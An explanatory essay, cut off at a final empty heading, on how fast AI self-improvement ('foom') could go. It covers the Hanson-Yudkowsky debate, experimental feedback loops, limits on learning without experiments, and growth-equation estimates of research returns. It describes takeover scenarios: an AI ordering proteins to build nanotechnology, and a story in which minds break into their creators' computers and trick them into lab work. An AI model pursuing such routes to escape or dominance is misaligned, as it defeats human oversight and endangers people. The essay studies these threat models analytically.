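# Foom and experimental feedback loops: what sets the speed of AI self-improvement

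## What do "foom" and "experimental feedback loop" mean?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long it would last, and guesses run from hours to decades. "Foom", originally a sound effect, means a fast takeoff, lasting days to months, that AI itself drives by improving AI. Its speed would depend on how good the AI is at coming up with ideas for improving AI and how quickly experiments can show which ideas work.

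Suppose an AI system at a research company proposes a change to how the company trains its models, and predicts that the next model will reach the same ability with half the computing power. The company can't tell from the proposal whether this is right, because many sensible-looking changes do nothing, or help small models and hurt large ones. So it trains one model with the change and one without, and compares them. Until the comparison finishes, the company has only a suggestion and no better AI. If the AI produced suggestions a thousand times faster, the company would have a thousand times as many comparisons to run.

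### From Good to the foom debate

The classic argument for an explosive takeoff comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would need to invent nothing more. The claim that such a machine could design better ones is close to true by definition, but the explosion is a forecast about repeating that step many times. The passage gives no rate for the explosion and no reason why the gains should keep coming.

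*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising, and possibly coining, the name "recursive self-improvement" for this repetition. In its broad sense, the name covers AI systems that help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Yudkowsky used it more narrowly, for an AI that improves its own mind and uses the improved mind to solve further problems. For example, an AI asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories might be using the old algorithm for its own memories. It could then install the new one in itself and work on the next problem with a better memory. In his view, the humans who invented farming and science did nothing comparable, because their brains stayed the same.

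In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued the case on a shared blog against the economist Robin Hanson, in posts that the two later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He expected a "fast, local increase in capability". Fast meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Local meant that one AI would become far smarter than anything else around and could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology. In his example, the AI gets its nanotechnology by ordering custom proteins over the internet, with a turnaround of seventy-two hours. Even the original foom therefore included a step where the AI has to wait for a physical process, which limits it to about ten rounds a month.

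His main reason was that an AI doing AI research improves whatever is making the improvements. Evolution improved brains and brains improved technology, but in each case whatever did the improving stayed roughly constant. The difference is like that between spending interest and reinvesting it. A bond whose owner spends the interest pays the same sum every year, so the total grows linearly (y = mt). If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the holding grows exponentially (dy/dt = my). At 5% a year, £100 comes to £350 after fifty years in the first case, counting the interest spent, and about £1,150 in the second. Yudkowsky's *hard takeoff* (2008) concludes that a process that reinvests in this way should either peter out or go foom. A gentle climb would need difficulty to rise at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

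A reader replied under the post that the bond equation works with any interest rate, so it can't distinguish fast growth from slow until somebody estimates the rate. That objection seems right. Yudkowsky declined to put numbers on the process because he expected bottlenecks and lucky finds to upset any calculation. Without numbers, his argument gives the shape of the growth curve but not its timescale.

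Hanson agreed that tools which improve one another can speed up progress, especially when the cycles are short and the tools help each other a lot, but he thought such bursts usually run out. He imagined a company called UberTool that plans to develop a set of mutually improving tools in private until it can dominate most industries, and asked what would convince an investor to back it. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought the team had the key insights but lacked the thousands of small ones that a large community of builders and users supplies. In 2010 he made the same point about cities, and thought minds were similar: cities work well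 because of many details that no planner could redesign all at once.

Yudkowsky attributed the difference to recursion, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input, and he thought Engelbart's project had too little of it. Hanson preferred to reason from the history of economic growth. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he writes that dozens of factors in growth have come and gone over a few million years, but growth has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, with humans, farming and industry. Each time, the gains spread more equally. He therefore doubted that one more factor, an AI able to change its own design, would cause a foom. Three events are too few to support a strong forecast, and Hanson himself called the evidence weak.

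Hanson described the scenario he was arguing against as a small project's machine in a basement that takes over the world in something like a weekend. The idea of a small project is now out of date. Today's frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, and they are deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But the takeoff could still be "local", in the sense that one large company could pull away from the rest. The same paper estimates that, once AI does expert-level research at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

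### One pass round the loop

An experimental feedback loop is the cycle of proposing a change, building it, testing it, learning from the result and proposing again. For example, an AI might propose a new rule for how much to adjust a network after each batch of training examples. It writes the rule into the training code, then trains two small networks on the same data with the same amount of computing power, one under the old rule and one under the new. It compares their errors on examples that neither was trained on. Two runs of the same method differ by chance, so it repeats the comparison with different random starting points. It also tries several sizes of network to see whether the gain grows or shrinks as networks get bigger. If the gain holds up, the next large model is trained with the new rule. If that model is better at research, it proposes the next change.

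The weak point of this arrangement is that small networks stand in for large ones. Experiments that use little computing power may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, as Chan and colleagues point out, although researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases. The full test is the large training run, which can take three months or more. The loop for training methods is therefore a quick loop inside a slow one, and the AI can run many small experiments before anybody learns whether their results hold at large scale.

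An AI that proposes a new chip can lay out the circuits and simulate them on existing computers, which catches many mistakes. Up to this point the work resembles the first example. Then a factory has to make the chip, and engineers have to package it, mount it on a board, switch it on and measure its speed, heat and errors. A flaw found only at this stage sends the design back for another round of manufacture. Even a chip that works perfectly improves nothing until the developer has large numbers of them and data centres to put them in. Chan and colleagues write that a company can put an improved AI back to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware typically waits on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. A commenter in the forum thread *As a FOOM skeptic, can I ask you to show your reasoning* wrote, "It's not a FOOM if it takes years between improvements,"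 since the rest of the world improves in the meantime.

The training method goes through a digital loop, whose tests run entirely on computers. The chip goes through a physical loop, whose tests need someone or something to make, move or measure matter. Digital loops rely on physical computers too, but each new test needs nothing beyond the machines already in place. The cycle time is the calendar time one pass through the loop takes. The philosopher Toby Ord calls it generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and argues that models of takeoff have neglected it.

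A loop is closed when it runs through every step without a human, whether it is digital or physical. If a researcher must approve each experiment on the training method, the loop is digital but open, and its cycle time includes waiting for approval over nights and weekends. A factory that designed, made and tested its own chips with no staff would be physical and closed. Most AI research today is still open. AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March, according to the company's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite.

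### Four different claims

Much of the confusion about foom comes from the term "recursive self-improvement", which people use in different ways. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, list these uses. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, reserve it for improvement that is fully autonomous. Ord uses it whether AI does a small part of the work or all of it, and includes gains that soon peter out. Someone can therefore say truthfully that recursive self-improvement has begun, and a listener can understand a much stronger claim than the speaker meant.

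The most modest of these claims is that some feedback exists, which has been true of AI for years. AI helped to find better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. Most other technologies have feedback too. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the period of GPT-4, observes that better chips run the software that designs chips, yet this has not led to runaway progress. It gives the example of a firm that spends $10 million a year making widgets. The firm puts $5 million into research and gets a process that is 3% more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year. The research does feed back into the business, but the savings take over sixteen years to cover its cost and are far too small to pay for another round.

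Full automation of AI research means that AI is able to do all the work. Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at the same cost. Even then, companies might keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in the number of human researchers or the amount of computing power. AI progress so far has relied on increasing computing power, so its speed doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself without that increase. Self-sustaining acceleration doesn't strictly require full automation, because a fixed number of people could keep working in the loop while AI contributed more.

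An intelligence explosion is larger still. Chan and colleagues define it as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They call it software-driven if it comes from software advances alone, without more or better chips. Cunningham and colleagues use the term more strictly, for abilities that go to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and the looser sense is the one relevant to foom. Acceleration can fall well short of that. For example, progress that went from 10% a year to 12% and then 14% would be accelerating, but it wouldn't be called an explosion.

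Good's argument goes from the second claim to the fourth in one sentence. That step can fail. Suppose that AI does all AI research, and that the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself. The successor achieves a 5% improvement and the next machine 2.5%, with each gain half the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

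There is some reason to expect the gains to shrink like that. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken substantially more research labour as the easy discoveries ran out. But automated research also adds to its own workforce. They calculate that at full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of American researchers took seventy years to grow that much. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of research.

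More labour helps only if research is short of labour. Good could treat the design of machines as purely intellectual, but testing them is not. Besides diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues list several things that could slow self-improvement: limits on data and on computing power for experiments, tasks that AI can't yet do, and processes that simply take time. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* underestimated how quickly AI would come to write most of the code at AI companies, but its remark that an army of virtual researchers would have more ideas than it had the computing power to try has held up better.

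None of this refutes Good, but "unquestionably" was too strong a word. Chan and colleagues think the evidence so far, which they call preliminary, is consistent with a software-driven explosion. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that today's feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it is getting stronger.

A loop that sustains itself may still be slow. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2008 with a pile of uranium, in which neutrons split atoms and so release more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 others, a single neutron gives rise to about 1,670 in all and the reaction dies away. If each leads to 1.0006, the number doubles about every 1,155 rounds. The gain per cycle determines whether there is a runaway, but its speed also depends on how long each cycle takes. Those 1,155 rounds last nineteen minutes if a round takes a second, and more than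 three years if it takes a day. For AI, the length of a cycle depends on whether the loop can be completed without steps in the physical world. If tests on existing computers are enough, takeoff can go at the pace of a digital loop. If some improvement needs a new chip or a laboratory measurement, everything that depends on that improvement has to wait for it.

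## How much can an AI learn by thinking instead of experimenting?

The number of times an AI has to build and test something matters as much as how long each round takes. Suppose human engineers need six rounds of manufacture to get a new kind of chip working. An AI that foresaw most of the flaws might need only two, and would finish in a third of the time even if the factory were no faster. People who expect a foom tend to think that a very intelligent AI could replace most experiments with thought. Sceptics think it would soon need new measurements to learn anything more.

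### Getting more from the same data

Yudkowsky argued that an AI could learn a great deal by thinking in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*, in which humans stand for the AI and the aliens who contact them stand for us. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140. Stars start to brighten or dim, one every second, and the pattern turns out to be a binary message from another universe. The first four million or so bits form a kind of picture, and another picture arrives every ten years. With a decade to think about each one, physicists work out a good part of the other universe's physics from the first few. The aliens think so slowly that half a billion years pass on Earth in three of their days. By the end, humanity has broken into their computers and built nanotechnology in their world.

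Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a webcam video of a falling apple. He means only that it would be one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's simpler theory. Yudkowsky accepts that the amount of data limits what an AI can learn, because each additional bit, the answer to a single yes/no question, can on average remove at most half of the remaining probability. But he thinks this limit is too far above human performance to be reassuring.

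The story is a weaker argument against the need for experiments than it seems. The humans learn from the senders' experiments by reading their physics papers. To build something, they still have to trick one of the senders into mixing the contents of some vials.

History suggests that people are slow to use what they already know. *Think Twice* (2013), an essay defending the idea of an intelligence explosion, points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight came in 1783. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to be a biologist, gives a more recent example in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks somebody good enough at making connections could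 make hundreds of discoveries like this. He may be right, but the example shows only that the idea came late. Biologists still had to test whether CRISPR would cut the right gene in a living cell.

An AI could also choose problems that need few experiments. An online explainer, *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, suggests that it could search all the technologies it might develop for the route that needs the least testing, even if humans would have chosen another. For example, if it could get cheaper computing from either a new material or better software, it would start with the software. This seems to me the most important point in favour of a fast takeoff, because it doesn't require the AI to learn an implausible amount from its data.

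### What the data leave out

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the opposing case in *Thinkism*, also published in 2008, on his blog The Technium. Thinkism is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His main example is ageing. He argues that nobody, however intelligent, could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature, because it doesn't contain the necessary measurements. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. He also says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations don't remove the delay, he argues, because somebody has to check them against the real process, which can't be sped up. He expects AI to speed up science but not to produce a burst of discoveries on the day it arrives.

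*Think Twice* replies that experimenters could run experiments faster, learn more from each, run many at once and choose more useful ones. It suggests that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. The essay offers no evidence for that ratio, and Kelly offers none against it. His examples show only that the number of experiments can't fall to zero, not that it must stay high.

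A computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked out what a video of the falling apple would show. Three frames could suggest that the apple speeds up as it falls. A few more would make a steady acceleration likely, and each frame after that would add less. None of them would show that masses attract each other, which is the central claim of Newton's theory. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. On video the apples would fall side by side without drawing together, which looks like evidence against attraction. To explain the fall with Newton's theory, the AI would have to assume an off-screen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. Assuming that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship would explain the same frames more simply.

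Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s. He needed a ball weighing about 160 kilograms, an extremely sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. As titotal says, nobody does that kind of experiment by accident. In the same post, titotal shows readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, asks how an AI might deduce general relativity from them, and later reveals that both are computer graphics, made by programs that contain no theory of gravity like Newton's or Einstein's.

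Yudkowsky's claim holds in a weak form, since an AI that listed all the fairly simple laws of motion might well include general relativity. But it would have no reason to choose general relativity over the others, and an engineer needs to know which law is true. A real AI would start with much more than three frames of video. It could read about general relativity in a textbook, along with most of what humans have ever measured. The important question for takeoff is how much more it could learn from those records than people have.

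Some sceptics of foom make a more general argument, which they call the curve of capability. They say that each doubling of resources tends to produce the same gain in ability. For example, each doubling of a chess program's computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points. They conclude that a system that improves itself keeps running into limits outside the part it is improving, and that the last of these is information, which has to come from the world. They add that researchers already substitute computing power for data wherever they can, so a lack of data already limits their work.

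Their opponents reply that humans make observations more slowly than physics allows and don't draw all the conclusions they could, so an AI might get far ahead of us before it reached the limit. I think this reply is logically valid, but it doesn't establish how much room for improvement there is, which surely differs from field to field.

### The price of a simulation

Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in ordinary matter. In principle, a computer could use it to work out how a new material or drug would behave, without any laboratory experiments. But an exact description has to cover every combination of positions that the electrons could take, and the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to store. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions. A single pair of atoms in table salt has 28 electrons, which makes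 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, combinations. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a computer would need to store a value for each combination before it could start calculating.

So physicists approximate, and more accurate approximations take more computing time. The time one popular method takes grows with the cube of the number of electrons, while the time a more accurate method takes grows with the fourth power. Suppose that for 100 electrons the faster method takes a minute and the more accurate one takes 100 minutes. For 10,000 electrons, the faster method would take about two years and the more accurate one about 19,000 years. The simplest version of the faster method is often wrong by a factor of two about the band gap, a property that helps determine whether a material is useful in a transistor or solar cell. Even the more accurate method can be off by around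 10% for some simple materials.

A superintelligence might find much better approximations, and quantum computers may help with some of these problems. Nobody knows how far such improvements could go. Even an inexact simulation can save a lot of laboratory work. A chemist with a thousand candidate materials can use a rough calculation to discard 900 of them and a slower one to discard another 90, then make and test the last ten.

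Some systems are hard to predict far ahead even when their equations are simple. Amodei gives the example of three bodies moving under one another's gravity, which even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. The motion is chaotic, meaning that tiny errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If errors grow tenfold every five days, measuring the starting positions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only fifteen days. Engineers can often avoid chaotic designs or correct a system's behavior as it runs, so chaos limits an AI more when it has to deal with a system it didn't design, such as the weather.

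AI research is unusual because its experiments can themselves be computations, as when a company tests a new training method. Simulating such an experiment perfectly takes as much computing as running it, so the AI saves nothing unless it has a shortcut, such as a smaller model or a theory that predicts the result.

### What AlphaFold replaced

The best real test of these arguments is AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Measuring one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 used the order of the molecules in the chain to predict many shapes about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

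Kelly illustrated the fallacy in *Thinkism* by quoting a scenario much like Yudkowsky's mail-order nanotechnology, in which a new AI first solves the protein folding problem in a few hours. A dozen years later, a computer program had solved much of that problem.

It relied on experimental data to do so, however. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured and deposited in a public archive over half a century. The system also compares each protein with its relatives in other species, which requires the gene sequences that biologists had spent decades collecting. Amodei notes that AlphaFold did far better than decades of careful physical modelling, so learning from old experiments worked better than deducing the answer from the laws of physics.

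The archive had been open to everyone for years, so Yudkowsky was right that people were leaving a great deal of information unused. AlphaFold has produced more than a thousand published predictions for each structure in its training set. But people first had to determine those training structures by experiment. AlphaFold also covers less than the experiments in a drug programme, because it predicts shape, and a drug designer also wants to know what a molecule does in a living body. Biologists often use the predictions to decide which experiments to do next.

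Other fields can repeat this success only if they have a large archive of past results that resemble the new cases. Nobody has one for the effects of anti-ageing treatments over several decades. An AI company is in a better position because it has records of its own past training runs. An AI that learned to predict results from those records might make many small experiments unnecessary. I expect its predictions would be worst for methods unlike anything the company had tried, and some of the largest gains may come from such methods.

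### The minimum number of tests

Information theory sets a minimum number of experiments, however intelligent the AI is. Suppose exactly one of a million equally likely hypotheses is true, and each test gives a yes or a no. The AI needs at least 20 tests to be sure of finding the true hypothesis. Nineteen tests can give only 2¹⁹, or 524,288, different patterns of answers, so some hypotheses would have to share a pattern. Twenty tests can give 1,048,576 patterns, which is enough if each test splits the remaining hypotheses in half.

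Real experiments sometimes give the wrong answer. If each result is wrong with probability *p*, the most that one test can carry, in bits, is

I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) use this formula in *Noisy searching* to work out how many tests a search requires. If one result in ten is wrong, the formula gives 1 − 0.332 − 0.137, or about 0.53 bits per test. Picking one hypothesis out of a million takes log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. Dividing 19.9 by 0.53 gives a minimum of about 38 tests on average. If three results in ten are wrong, the minimum is about 168. If half are wrong, the results give no information, so no number of tests will help.

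The reason is that each unreliable answer, like a bad telephone line, carries only a limited amount of information, however cleverly someone chooses the questions. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) studies the related problem of putting items in order and treats each true answer as a message that passes through a faulty channel. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that in a large search, accepting a 5% chance of ending up with the wrong answer lowers the minimum number of questions by only about 5%.

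Intelligence can still make a big difference to how many tests an experimenter needs above the minimum. An experimenter who did each of the 20 tests once would get them all right only 12% of the time. Doing each test seven times and going with the majority would make the final answer about 95% certain, but would take 140 tests. Someone who chose each test based on all the results so far could save well over half of those. Dereniowski and colleagues show that in large searches, a good strategy needs only slightly more tests than the minimum.

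Better prior knowledge lowers the minimum number of tests. If an AI can rule out 99.9% of the million hypotheses before it starts, leaving a thousand, 19 tests may be enough instead of 38. It gains more if it can tell which hypothesis is likely to be true. If it rightly gives one hypothesis a 90% chance and spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest of the million, only about 2.5 bits of uncertainty remain, and the minimum falls to an average of about five tests. This saving requires the AI to be correct nine times out of ten when it is 90% confident, and the only way to check that is to compare its past predictions with results.

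*Think Twice* describes a study in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits, and takes this as a sign that great discoveries may need surprisingly little data. But the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like. People who had never seen him couldn't have named him even from a perfect photograph. For those who had, 168 bits was plenty, since picking one face out of 10,000 familiar ones takes only about 13.

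An AI could also look for tests with more than two outcomes. A measurement with a thousand distinguishable outcomes can provide up to about ten bits, so two of them could provide as much information as 20 yes/no tests. The AI would still have to choose the right measurement, since, as titotal points out, a 400-megapixel camera provides very little information with the lens cap on.

### Tests that have to wait for each other

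Running more tests doesn't always take more time. Suppose a factory has a million samples, and exactly one of them is contaminated. A technician numbers the samples in binary, which takes 20 digits, and prepares 20 mixtures. The first contains a drop of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a drop of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the tests are reliable, each result gives one digit of the contaminated sample's number. The technician can plan all 20 tests in advance and run them at the same time, so they take only as long as one.

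Now suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature at which a new alloy fails, and there are a million possible values. Each test heats one piece of the alloy to one temperature and shows whether the answer lies above or below it. The engineer can still find the answer with 20 tests by halving the range each time, but can't choose the second temperature before seeing the first result. The 20 tests take 20 rounds. Running several tests at once reduces the number of rounds, at a price:

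| Tests in each round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

If each round of tests takes a week, nine furnaces cut the search from 20 weeks to six, and 99 cut it to three. Eliminating the last few rounds takes a huge number of furnaces. An AI with a lot of equipment and little time would accept a lot of waste, as human companies do when they're in a hurry.

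When each test depends on the result of the one before, an AI can try to prepare for every possible result by running all the tests it might need at once. For a chain of three yes/no tests, that means seven tests: one for the first step, two for the second and four for the third. A chain of 20 would need more than a million. The AI can't do this if the second experiment uses something that the first one produces, such as a strain of bacteria or a working microscope. It then needs as many rounds of experiments as there are steps. Automated laboratories could shorten each round, but they wouldn't reduce the number of rounds.

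Amodei bases his forecast for biology partly on this. He thinks many discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so millions of AI researchers could work on them in parallel. But he also thinks researchers must repeat experiments and redesign equipment an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce. He guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He is open to a thousand years' progress in that time, but very sceptical of a hundred years' progress in one. This is an informed guess, not a calculation. Still, it makes sense to doubt the one-year figure more, because extra researchers can work on more problems at once but can't speed up a series of experiments beyond the time its steps take in sequence.

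### Questions that thought can settle

An AI can answer a question by thinking if the answer follows from what it already knows and it has enough computing power to work it out. Mathematical proof is the clearest example. If an AI finds a way to multiply matrices in fewer steps, it can prove that the method is correct without running it. It can also check that a chip's circuits do what the design requires. An AI can also answer some empirical questions by thinking, such as the shapes of many proteins, when existing measurements contain an answer that nobody has worked out yet.

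An AI can't settle a question by thinking alone when two hypotheses fit all the existing evidence equally well but make different predictions. It can guess that the simpler one is true, and the guess will often be right. For example, small models may not show whether a new training method will also help large ones. The AI could make a well-informed guess, and could design one medium-sized run that would teach it more than twenty badly chosen ones. With a new manufacturing process, it might go straight to the most promising recipe and skip the fifty that human engineers would have tried first. It would still have to send that recipe to the factory and wait to see whether the chips worked.

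## How strong must the loop be for progress to speed itself up?

If AI did all the research at an AI company, and every test could run at once on the company's own computers, progress would speed up as long as the AI's research ability grew faster than the research got harder. Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for comparing these two rates, and several groups have recently used it to estimate which would be faster.

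### The growth equation

Let A be the quality of a company's software. Researchers often measure it by the computing power it takes to train a model to some fixed standard, so if new methods halve that amount, A has doubled. Let E be research effort, which is roughly the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues write the speed of progress as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) shows how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the speed of progress. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate, or the proportional speed of progress:

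growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1 and the staff stays the same size, each doubling of quality halves the growth rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long. A company with human researchers has to keep hiring to maintain its pace.

With automated researchers, better software supplies the extra staff. If a new method halves the computing power it takes to run one AI researcher, the same computers can run twice as many. E then grows in proportion to A, so E = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes

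growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. If the two are equal, progress is exponential at a steady rate. Researchers call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort, and they usually state the condition for accelerating progress as r > 1.

The ratio r is also the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research doubles quality twice, so the company can run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of research takes twice as much work, but four times the workforce can finish it in half the time. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows by only 41% while the work still doubles, so the next doubling of research takes longer.

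The step from A to E is a strong assumption. It fits improvements that make AI cheaper to run. But improvements in training give the company a more capable AI instead of more copies of the old one, and nobody knows how many copies of the old AI would match one better AI at research. Chan and colleagues assume that research effort still rises in proportion, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

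### Seventeen months or six years

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. When software quality doubles, so does the automated workforce, which by itself would make progress 2^1.40 (about 2.64) times as fast. But ideas also get harder to find, which divides the speed by 2^1.01 (about 2.01). Progress is therefore about 1.31 times as fast, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

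The calculation uses 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. The second doubling takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at the starting rate takes about five weeks.

Slightly different exponents give a very different result. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1.0, doubling the workforce makes progress 1.74 times as fast, but the greater difficulty halves the speed. Each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the last. The table gives the total time, in months, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months in every case:

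| Gain in software quality | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = β | λ = 0.8, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 times | 10.6 | 13.5 | 15.6 |
| 64 times | 15.2 | 27 | 39 |
| 512 times | 17.3 | 40.5 | 75 |

The accelerating loop reaches a 512-fold gain in under a year and a half, while the fading one takes more than six years. But the accelerating loop reaches an eightfold gain only five months before the fading one, so a company with imprecise measurements might not know for most of the first year which kind of loop it had.

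At the fast end, where every doubling takes 76% as long as the last, the equation predicts infinite software quality after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues point out that this is impossible, because some problems have to be solved in order and computers have a maximum speed. They expect r to fall below 1 eventually, but nobody knows how much progress would come first. Economists have mainly tested equations like this one against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in the example.

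The λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress more than twice as fast, even though large teams tend to duplicate work. This matters because how quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, while r depends only on their ratio. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.58, r would be almost the same as in the example, but progress would take more than two years to become ten times as fast.

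The example also assumes that progress starts at today's pace. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that full automation would make progress jump before any feedback took effect, because a company could run so many automated researchers. Suppose progress became ten times as fast straight away, and the loop then faded as in the last column of the table. The 512-fold gain would take seven and a half months instead of 75. A loop with r below 1 could therefore still produce a foom if the initial jump were big enough and the fading slow enough.

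### Estimating r from past research

Chan and colleagues take their exponents from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r in a 2025 analysis for the research group Epoch AI. During a period of steady growth, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If quality doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in a subfield and compared that number's growth with existing estimates of software progress.

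They did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which an AI learns by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% ranges of 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The first two ranges include values below 1, where progress fades, and the range for language models starts just above 1. The 17-month example assumes that the average of the central estimates is right, though the ranges around them are wide.

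Even the speed of past software progress is hard to establish. Forethought collected estimates of how long it took to halve the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance. Halving took about 16 months for training image-recognition systems between 2012 and 2019, and about eight months for training language models, with a 95% range of five to 14. The cost per word of running a language model halved about every 3.6 months, but that partly reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settled on about six months for both training and running. It concluded that AI software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1.

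Past progress may not be a good guide to a different kind of AI. Forethought also cites a broad study of algorithms, which found that close to half of the algorithm families it examined had seen almost no improvement on large problems over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. In computer chess, where ratings give an unusually good record of software quality, another group's central estimate of r is 0.83, with a range extending just above 1.

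Chan and colleagues give reasons to think the true value of r for AI research is lower than the estimates. Companies were rapidly adding computing power during the same years, and some of the progress may have come from that. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. If computing power had stayed the same, researchers would have gained less from inventing it. This objection is serious because a software-driven explosion would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips.

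Cunningham and colleagues raise a possible answer in an appendix. Researchers may have found methods suited to a growing stock of computers because they expected the stock to grow. If the stock were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at its existing size. Nobody knows how many such methods there are, because companies have had little incentive to look for them.

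The estimates may also be too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better scaffolding (the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts). Forethought cites an analysis in which individual improvements of this kind often raised performance in a particular area as much as training with five times the computing power. Counting researchers may also understate the value of greater ability, since a very large number of mediocre researchers might never make a discovery that one exceptional researcher would.

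Measuring research effort by counting authors can make the estimate of r too high or too low. Computer vision researchers developed residual connections, links that carry information past part of a network, and language models rely on them. A count of language researchers omits this contribution. If the uncounted effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, total effort grew more slowly than the estimate assumes, and the true r is higher. If it grew faster, the true r is lower.

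### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

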